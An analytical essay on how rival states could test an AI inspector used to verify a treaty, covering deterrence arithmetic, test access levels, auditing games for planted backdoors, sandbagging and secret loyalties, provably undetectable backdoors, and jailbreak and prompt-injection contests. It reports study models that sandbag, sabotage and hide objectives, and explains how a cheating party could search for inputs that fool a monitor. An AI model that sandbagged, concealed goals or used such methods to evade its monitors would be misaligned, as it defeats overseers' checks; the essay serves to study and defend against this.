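Commenters on Cankaya's draft object that a cheater could hide among an inspector's false alarms, and an inspector with this many is open to that objection. The cheater would only have to break the rules in ways that resemble the inspector's usual mistakes.

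Cankaya's case for imperfect inspection relies on deterrence. The draft assumes a covert adversary, a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that wants to cheat only if it can stay hidden. Such a party has reason to comply when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of being caught, C is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating.

The million-item example supports both arguments. Suppose investigators can examine 50 of the day's 1,009 alarms, picked at random, and can always tell cheating from error. A violation has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, and each alarm has a 5% chance of being investigated, so p is about 4.5%. A country considering a single violation would be deterred only if the penalty were more than 22 times the gain. But a country that committed ten violations a day would have a 37% chance of being exposed on the first day and would almost certainly be exposed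 within two weeks. Deterrence can therefore work against sustained cheating despite many false alarms, but it works much less well against a single violation with a large gain.

The weak point is the assumption that investigators can recognise cheating. If they mistook four out of five real violations for errors, p would fall below 1%. Cankaya accepts that testing must identify the typical false alarms and their causes. The draft also calls for an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more information than the last, that ends in a finding of technical error or malice. It does not work out what those steps would be.

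The calculation also assumes that each violation has an independent chance of being caught. A host that has found an input the inspector always misses can use it every day without raising an alarm, so an acceptance test has to search for such inputs as well as measure rates.

The parties can base the limit for false alarms on the number they can investigate. If the inspector checks a million items a day and the parties can investigate 50, the limit would be 0.005%, one-twentieth of the rate in the example. The penalty is a political matter that no test of the inspector can settle.

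### Who writes the test plan

If the parties write one plan together and run only the tests in it, both see every result and neither can later deny a failure. But a party that built the inspector would know the tests in advance. It could train the model to pass them, or choose a backdoor trigger that appears in none of them. A party that put its best methods into the plan would also show its rival what it can detect.

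*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, with 16 H100 chips running real work. Lucid builds and repairs the system being tested, which is meant to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and controls the red team, the group that attacks the system to find weaknesses. The planned attacks include forged power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. The two organisations agree before testing how they will publish the results, and they publish failures too.

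Lucid has also set targets for a pass. Estimates of computing based on power use must be within 10% of a benchmark, and Lucid must fix every high or critical fault that the tests reveal. Another target is to detect any unauthorised move of the chips, but it has no limit on misses or false alarms, so it is unclear how many successful detections would be enough.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm in the same field, describes the testbed as already operating. The testbed is a good model for keeping builders away from the test plan, but the institute is Lucid's partner, not its rival, and the system under attack is monitoring equipment rather than an AI inspector. Lucid Computing says the system is not ready for a treaty.

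Rivals would do better to use both joint and private tests. Joint tests can check that the output is reproducible, the proofs are valid and the error rates on agreed material are within the limits. Each party can look for backdoors and misleading inputs in private tests, using methods the other never sees. The arms-control scheme for warhead detectors also combined a joint test with private examination in the monitoring party's laboratory.

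If a party keeps its test plan from the builder, the builder can't warn it that a test measures the wrong thing. The parties can still get this advice on the joint tests.

Private tests create a different problem, because a party that wants to leave the agreement could claim to have found a flaw and refuse to describe it. The parties should agree in advance what evidence must support a private objection. The clearest evidence would be a failing case that the other side can run on the frozen version, if the objecting party can share it without revealing how it found the flaw. Before anyone knows which side the joint tests will embarrass, the parties should also agree to record every result, including failures.

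## Query-only or white-box access

The testers' level of access to the inspector affects what a private test can find. With query-only access, also called black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can read the model's weights and internal activity, and run or modify copies of it. Rivals have reason to argue over which kind to allow, because the access that helps a party find flaws before adoption also helps it exploit them afterwards.

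### Levels of access

There are several levels of access between query-only and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels that the table applies to an inspector.

| Access | What testers can do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send test files and read the verdicts | Error rates on those files, and failures that somebody thinks to try |
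| Output probabilities | See how strongly the model favoured each possible answer | Correct verdicts that were nearly wrong |
| Internal activity | Record the numbers the model computes as it reads | Signs that it recognised a violation but reported compliance |
| Retraining copies | Train a copy further and compare it with the original | Abilities that the model has but does not show |
| Full weights | All of the above, and calculate which changes to a file would alter the verdict | Failures too rare to find by trial and error |
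| Training data and history | Read what the model learned from and who handled it | Planted examples, and people who could have planted them |

Each added level of access gives testers more information to guide their search for failures. Suppose an inspector answers True on two files. A query-only tester sees no difference between them, but a tester who can see the probabilities might find 99.9% for one and 51% for the other, which makes the second file the better place to look for a failure. With full weights, testers can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to work towards a failure instead of guessing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list unusual gradient patterns among the ways to detect a backdoor without seeing the training code.

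A tester has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger by guessing. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. A tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all.

Query-only access also reveals less about an inspector than about a chatbot. Rowstron's output filter allows only four answers, so each query gives the tester at most two bits of information. Casper and colleagues point out that query-only testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The parties should therefore also let testers query the model without the filter and read whatever it writes. Many of the query methods in the experiments below need the model's free text, so they would not work on a finished inspector.

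Cen and Alur (2024) make the best case for queries in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that every auditor should have at least query access, and that full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Queries require few resources, work on any type of model and do not expose the owner's technology. They also produce clearer evidence, because nobody can dispute that an output came from the system, while people can disagree about what its internal activity means. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended. This limitation matters more when the parties are rivals, because they need to know whether a flaw is a mistake or a backdoor.

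The point about evidence still holds for an inspector. But testers can use white-box access to search for a flaw and then present it as a failing case, which requires no theory about the model's internal activity.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers have measured the value of access with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025, using a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three auditing teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

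That result favours deeper access, but one query-only team is very little evidence. The winning teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (making sense of a model's internal activity). The agent found the hidden objective in 42% of its attempts.

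The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game on sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. A sandbagging inspector would seriously threaten an agreement because it would fail to report violations it could recognise, and these failures would look like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed badly unless the input contained a hidden signal, and three were honest. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to examine the models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but could not retrain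 them or use gradients. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain copies.

The auditors gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Before retraining access | After retraining access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

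Under the game's rules, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

The auditors had the weights from the beginning, so query-only access did not cause this failure. White-box access helps testers little if they lack methods they trust, and these auditors relied mainly on transcripts and prompts because they did not trust their readings of internal activity. Those readings correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms over the harmless habits.

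Retraining helped more. Retraining on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's weak task or on Yew. Later analysis suggested that doing so would have led them to classify both models correctly. But retraining also improved some honest models, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

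Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The rules also barred the red team from training its models specifically to defeat white-box detectors. A hostile state would ignore that restriction, so real auditors could do worse than those in the study.

Auditing worked much better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and added two honest versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who read a selection of them classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the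 agent combined thousands of them.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteur models to hide, and some of the models wrote out their intention to do harm. Conversations alone can therefore expose a model that doesn't try to hide. They are useful for catching carelessness, but not sabotage by a rival intelligence service.

### Where auditing stands in late 2026

AuditBench is the broadest comparison of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in four ways, and trained each model not to confess. The behaviours ranged from obvious ones, such as flattery, to subtle ones, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

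The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. No white-box tool did as well on average. One, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3% because the model often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor then investigated them.

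These results only partly contradict the case for white-box access. The black-box tools needed a bare model that would continue any text, which a finished inspector does not allow. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence from the tools. A party with white-box access can also use every black-box tool. This suggests that access to the weights alone adds little and that testers need practice with the tools before the acceptance test.

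The averages also make the auditor look too effective. Success was highest on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, average success across all tools fell to 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A rival planting a hidden behaviour would choose the method hardest to detect, so 22.2% is the better guide.

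One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles that of an inspector who treats one host more leniently. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic.

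In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a more dangerous kind of favouritism by training three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the right conditions, but in no more than 1% when a different politician was involved. Five query methods detected nothing, whether the testers knew only that a secret loyalty might exist or also knew what kind of conversation would activate it.

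Knowing the politician's name helped, and 17% of direct questions to one model then revealed the loyalty. Rivals usually know whom to suspect, so their testers would start with this advantage. At that rate, 20 independent questions would have about a 98% chance of revealing the loyalty at least once. But when the planted examples made up only about 3% of the training data, 150 attempts revealed nothing, even with the politician's name.

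Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. An AI monitor that rated samples of 100 training conversations picked out planted ones even when they were a small share of the total, though it also flagged more innocent ones as that share fell. But sampling works poorly when the share is tiny. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a training set contains 100 million documents, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 250. Testers would have to screen the whole set and would need evidence that the builder had trained the model only on that set.

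Training records also matter because someone other than the two rivals may have planted the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then learned from, which let users get past its safety rules. The paper describes methods for auditing both models and training data as significantly underdeveloped.

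A newer method, described in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), trains a second model, called a student, to imitate the suspect model and then questions the student instead, since it may conceal less. Given three answers, an AI auditor at least partly identified the hidden behaviour in 78% of cases with students and 38% with the original models. The experiment somewhat favoured the students, because the researchers used their knowledge of the hidden behaviour to pick the version of each student that revealed it most often. Given 50 answers to a direct question, the auditor identified the exact behaviour more often in the original models than in the students.

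False alarms are a serious weakness of this method. When the auditor directly questioned an ordinary model with no planted behaviour, it correctly reported that there was none in only 8% of cases. It usually reported that the model was trying to keep users engaged. A monitoring party that relied on such an auditor would reject nearly every sound inspector.

Most of these experiments used auditors that are now well behind the best models, and a stronger auditor might do better. The models under audit are also getting stronger, and some may recognise that they are being tested. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a careful way to test a current auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The auditor can query medical prediction models but cannot look inside them. Some of the models have planted flaws, and these reply in exactly the same format as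 the clean ones, so that an error message cannot reveal the flaw. The design resembles the blind test that Brotz proposed for methods of examining treaty equipment.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better auditors will not remove every backdoor, because mathematicians have proved that some are undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider classifiers, which sort inputs into categories as an inspector sorts records into compliant and non-compliant. A backdoor is undetectable if a tester who receives either a clean model or a backdoored one, with equal chance, cannot tell which it is much better than by guessing:

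Pr(correct guess) ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε is so small that no practical amount of testing could exploit it. The tester may use any efficient method, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows.

For query-only access, the result is that every classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the clean one by queries. Such a tester cannot find even one input on which the two differ, despite being able to query both. A larger query quota would therefore not help against such a backdoor. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption. The result does not apply to testers who can read the weights.

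Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for white-box access, covering two simple families of models, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In these families, a backdoor can remain undetectable even if the tester has the complete model and all its training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, and researchers have not found one. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so clean data and a correct training program do not guarantee a model without a backdoor.

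Nobody would build an inspector from either of these families. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors in general models can be undetectable under white-box access, and studies the question for networks that their builders have deliberately scrambled. A party could refuse to accept a scrambled inspector. White-box testers may be able to find any backdoor in an ordinary language model, but there is no proof that they can.

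The parties could instead try to prevent a backdoor from getting in. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers that several parties generated together so that no single party controlled them. Two rivals could train an inspector this way, but the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself. It also would not help if one side supplied the expertise, because that side could choose a method or data that suited it. Adding noise to the inspector's inputs might disrupt a trigger, though an attacker who knew what noise to expect could prepare for it. Further training is also unreliable, since some of these backdoors survive it.

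### Searching in private after adoption

A party that takes a copy of the weights to test on its own computers can keep searching them for failures after it joins the agreement. Its role as a monitoring party gives it a reason to find failing cases so that somebody can fix them, but it is also a host and can use the same cases to hide violations.

Suppose one in a million ways of disguising a violation would fool the inspector. A host limited to 10,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If the host had its own copy and could try a million disguises a day, it would have a 63% chance within a day and a 99.9% chance within a week. With gradients, it would probably need far fewer attempts.

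A party that wants to cheat also has more time than the testers, because an acceptance test might last a few weeks or months while the agreement might last for years. If both sides keep copies of a frozen version, the total effort spent secretly looking for failures will eventually exceed what the testers could do beforehand. The inspector therefore becomes less reliable with age, even though it has not changed.

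Withholding the weights reduces this danger but does not remove it. Casper and colleagues count as query-only those attacks that a tester develops on one model and then tries on another, because similar models often share weaknesses. A host could likewise practise on a model similar to the inspector. If the parties build the inspector from a model with public weights, every host already has the essential part, and only the instructions and surrounding software could remain secret.

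The builder is a harder problem, because limiting the testers' access doesn't stop the builder from running private searches. If an American company trains the inspector and China can only query it, only the American side has the weights and the training history, which make it best placed to run those searches.

### Three ways to arrange access

Each party could take home a full copy of the inspector, the parties could test it together in a sealed facility, or each could get a fixed number of queries.

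| | Full copy at home | Sealed joint facility | Query quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can find | The most, since they can use any method for as long as they like | Almost as much, within the time and computing power available | Error rates and poorly hidden flaws |
| What they keep | The whole model, for unlimited private search | Whatever notes and failing cases the rules let them take out | Their queries and the answers |
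| Whether access is equal | Formally, but the side with more computers and experts gains more | Yes, if neither side has a copy elsewhere | Only if neither side built the model or has its weights |

In the sealed facility, testers can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that testing on the owner's premises would be the best format but was not yet feasible. They expected outside testers to work remotely, which exposes the model to theft and tampering by states and other capable attackers.

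In a facility shared by rivals, each side also wants to hide its testing methods from the other. Testers who load their best tools onto a computer that the rival prepared may reveal those tools to the rival. Each side could instead bring its own computers and agree that they will never leave the building. After the tests, both sides would watch as everything that had stored the weights or the tools was destroyed. The two sides would again dispute who gets the last private look at these machines, but the machines would be in use for weeks rather than years.

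The rules also have to cover what testers take away from the tests. A failing case may be only a page long, and a tester can memorise the idea behind it. Banning all notes would stop testers from reporting properly to their own government, but allowing notes lets each side leave with some of the failures it found. Even so, each side would leave with much less than if it had a copy of the model, which it could use to produce new failures whenever it needed them.

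The sealed facility is probably the best of these arrangements for an inspector with secret weights, but only if neither rival built it or the builder gives up its own copies. It is hard to confirm that a builder has deleted every copy. Training the inspector inside the facility would avoid that problem but would be very expensive. If the weights are public, both sides may as well test at home, since the sealed facility would slow down honest testers without stopping a cheater.

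A query quota suits parties that mainly worry about ordinary errors, such as two companies checking each other's compliance with simple rules. It should not satisfy a state that fears a backdoor. If the rival runs the computer that answers the queries, it can also read every test.

### What AI companies allow outside assessors

AI companies have recently had to decide how much outside assessors may see. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection. OpenAI also let METR read the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication.

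Anthropic offered much more in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

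OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

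OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly a better model for an acceptance test, because a tester with a fixed scope can look for flaws only where the builder has agreed to let it look.

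Both companies let assessors see how they develop models, as well as the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught several recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Its points about how a company uses its models internally matter less to a party that will receive only a frozen inspector. But backdoors are also introduced during development, and testers who have seen the training records and questioned the staff would know better where to look for them.

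Rivals would find it much harder to agree to access on these terms. The companies chose their assessors, can expect goodwill from them and have a commercial interest in looking open. Few American companies would let Chinese government engineers work in their offices on company laptops. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

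Two of the terms would transfer easily to an agreement between rivals. The parties could list in advance the only kinds of information that a builder may withhold, as Anthropic did. They could also give each tester the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research obtained from OpenAI. A party with only query access could then say so when reporting that it found no backdoor.

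## How much testing, for how long, and how often

Testers can run an inspector on a large random sample of cases and count its errors, or they can do an adversarial search, looking for inputs that make it fail. They can use statistics to calculate how many random cases they need. No such formula exists for adversarial search, so the parties have to judge how much is enough from how long skilled attackers have needed to break other AI systems.

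### What a clean run proves

Suppose an inspector gets a fraction p of cases wrong. The chance that it handles n cases in a row without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. So if the testers run n cases and see no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. An inspector with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

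To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the testers therefore need 30,000 cases without an error. They need 60,000 for the false-alarm limit of 0.005%, which would let investigators keep up with a million items a day. They need 30 million for a rate of one in ten million, at which an honest host would get a daily report with no false alarms nine days out of ten. Some error rates are too low for any test to show. The testers have to prepare compliant files for the false-alarm tests and files with real violations for the missed-violation tests. A 1% limit on missed violations requires only 300 cases without an error for each kind of violation.

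Running the test files takes much less time than preparing them. At a minute per file, 100 copies of the inspector would get through 30,000 files in five hours. But if experts spent ten minutes writing and checking each file, preparing the set would take 5,000 hours of their time.

A test that allows no errors will also fail many good inspectors. If the permitted error rate is one in 10,000, an inspector that errs half as often has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a mistake. One that errs a tenth as often still fails about one time in four. A larger test that allows a few errors fails fewer good inspectors. With 100,000 cases and up to four errors allowed, an inspector at the permitted rate passes about 3% of the time, while one at a tenth of that rate passes more than 99% of the time.

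These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. If an AI produced the 30,000 files from 100 templates, and the inspector's mistakes depend mainly on the template, the testers effectively have about 100 cases and can show only that the error rate is below 3%. Running the same file again adds no information, because a frozen version with reproducible output will give the same answer.

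The host can more easily make its tests resemble real use. It cares most about false alarms, and it can test for them in private on its own real records. The monitoring party cares most about missed violations, and to test for these it has to invent both the rival's records and the violations hidden in them.

### Why random tests miss a backdoor

Random testing fails against a backdoor because a cheating host does not choose its inputs at random. Imagine an inspector that approves any file with a certain 40-bit trigger in its title, such as eight characters from a set of 32. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible triggers. If each query tries one at random, the chance that a billion queries will hit the right one is about

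10⁹ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or 0.1%. After a billion clean queries, the 3/n rule would correctly put the error rate on random inputs below three in a billion. But a host that knows the trigger can put it on every file it wants to hide, and the inspector will then miss every one of those violations.

If the trigger worked anywhere in a file, the testers could try 10,000 strings at once by putting them all in one file. A billion such files would almost certainly expose a 40-bit trigger. The rival could respond with an 80-bit trigger, which would take only eight more characters and multiply the number of possibilities by 1.1 trillion.

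### Forecasting rare errors from near misses

Random tests can reveal more about ordinary errors if the testers also record how close the inspector came to a wrong answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted output, even if the model did not produce it in the test. The paper then used the highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest probability in a much larger one.

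Researchers have found that when the number of queries n goes up tenfold, −log(−log p) tends to rise by a constant amount, where p is the probability of a bad output on the worst query. Suppose an inspector's probability of giving the wrong verdict is 0.1% on the worst of 100 files and 1% on the worst of 1,000. Extending this trend gives about 5% for the worst of 10,000 files and 13% for the worst of 100,000. If the inspector always gives the more likely of two possible verdicts, it will make an error once this probability passes 50%, which would take about 47 million files. In practice, the method fits the trend line to the ten highest probabilities, because two points would be too unreliable.

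Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Their forecasts never covered more than 1,000 times the sample size, so the figure of 47 million files above goes well beyond their evidence.

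In an acceptance test, the parties can use the method to spot, with little effort, an inspector that has passed 30,000 cases but came close to failing several. They need access to the output probabilities, or many repeated runs with the random choice of words switched on. The method does not help much against cheating, because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries resemble real ones and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. A backdoored inspector may also produce no near misses, since without the trigger it may be as confident and correct as a clean one.

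### How long skilled attackers take

The best evidence on adversarial search comes from contests and bounties that pay people to get past the safeguards of AI models, though none appears to have involved an inspector. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which people had to attack using text hidden in the files, emails and web pages that an agent reads. A host could attack an inspector in the same way.

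Other tests look for a universal bypass (usually called a universal jailbreak), one method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties for breaking the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal bypass for each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

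| Source | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts, $171,800 in prizes | Over 62,000 successes, with every model failing |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts, $40,000 in prizes | 8,648 successes, with every model failing |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Newest filter, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious flaw, no universal bypass |
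| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Four models | Several hundred thousand automated prompts | Grok 4.5 broken for $58, and no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000 |

In both public contests, the organisers paid less than $5 in prizes for each success. The most robust model in the contest on hidden text, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted 99.5% of attempts but failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

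The bounty cannot show that the new filter is harder to break than the old one, although the results look much better. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with five serious flaws in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one flaw or none about 48% of the time, even if the attempts were independent.

The result also depends on who does the searching. Nobody in the bounty found a universal bypass for that previous version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A party that relied on the bounty alone would have believed, after more than half a million attempts, that the filter had no universal bypass.

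The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's government experts found a universal bypass in every system they had tested. For requests about biological weapons, this took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Defenders made real progress, but seven hours is still only one working day. Protection also varied by type of request. One model resisted bypass for about five hours on biological requests but only 10 minutes on others.

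The later evidence from 2026 is mixed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found a method that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. In February, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses for the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's July results on newer models are more encouraging, but FAR.AI says they are "not a certificate of safety". It held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal bypasses about tenfold, and a state could easily afford to spend $14,000.

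An inspector may be easier to break than these safeguards, because a cheating host may need only one wrong verdict, while a universal bypass has to get a model to answer many different requests in detail. But contestants see at once whether an attack has worked, and a host without its own copy of the inspector might not.

These figures suggest that a serious adversarial search needs at least hundreds of hours from experts with automated tools. Six people working full time would take about seven weeks to put in 1,736 hours, which is 18 times the 96 person-hours that the Open Skies Treaty allows one country's examiners to spend on an aircraft on the ground.

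### Dividing the effort

Rivals could agree to spend equal hours on testing, to use equal computing power, or to let each side spend what it likes.

Equal testing hours are almost impossible to check, though they sound fair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in an earlier Anthropic bounty worked about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, even though the researchers had logs of every query and surveyed the participants. A rival would have far less information about work in another country's laboratory.

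Some testers can also try far more disguises in an hour than others. Suppose one in a million disguises fools the inspector. In 100 hours, a team that tries 50 disguises an hour by hand has about a 0.5% chance of finding one, while a team whose software tries 10,000 an hour has a 63% chance.

Computing power is easier to measure, at least in a sealed facility where both sides can count the chips and the days. But a side with better attack software gets more from each chip. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI built an AI attacker to harden GPT-5.6 against hidden commands and considered the attacker too effective to release. If an American party could use such a tool and a Chinese party had nothing similar, their tests would be very unequal even with equal computing power.

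When both parties have their own copies of the inspector, neither can enforce a limit on the other's spending on tests, so the only workable rule is to let each spend what it likes. Unequal spending is less unfair than it looks, because each party only needs to satisfy itself, and more testing by one side does not weaken the other side's tests. However, the richer side could use its extra testing to find cases where the inspector fails and exploit them later. A spending limit would not prevent this, because nobody could tell whether that side had stopped searching.

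The parties should therefore agree on a guaranteed minimum amount of testing instead of a maximum. Each would be entitled to a set number of weeks with the frozen version and a set amount of computing power in a sealed facility. A small state could share its entitlement with an ally that has better tools. Equal computing power works well for the joint tests because both sides see what the chips are doing.

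### When to stop

The test could end on a fixed date, or after a set period in which nobody reports a new serious flaw. A fixed date is simple, but it could arrive while testers are still finding a flaw every week, which would mean the inspector isn't ready.

A quiet period does depend on the results, and the parties can apply the 3/n rule to it by counting hours of work instead of cases. Six full-time testers put in 960 hours in four weeks. If they find nothing, they can be 95% confident that they would find serious flaws no faster than about one every 320 hours. This is weak evidence, because at the rate in Anthropic's latest bounty, one flaw in about 1,736 hours, the testers would have a 58% chance of finding no further flaws in those four weeks.

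The result also applies only to these testers and their current methods, so a better team might find a flaw on its first day. Comparing the flaws two teams found can give a rough idea of how many remain, but only if the teams are willing to share their findings.

Flaws may also keep turning up indefinitely. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing by the end of the contest. If every success restarted the testing period, a test like that would never finish, so the parties need to define a new flaw as one with a new cause. For example, one contestant scored 63 successes in 21 scenarios with almost identical text, and a sensible rule would count these as one flaw.

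The parties also need to define what counts as a serious flaw before the test begins. SecurityWeek reports that soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards, and Anthropic disputed the claim. Two rivals in the middle of an acceptance test would find such a dispute even harder to settle. They could define a serious flaw as any reproducible case in which the inspector misses a violation of an agreed kind.

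A party that wants to delay the agreement, or to hurry the other side into it, can exploit any of these rules.

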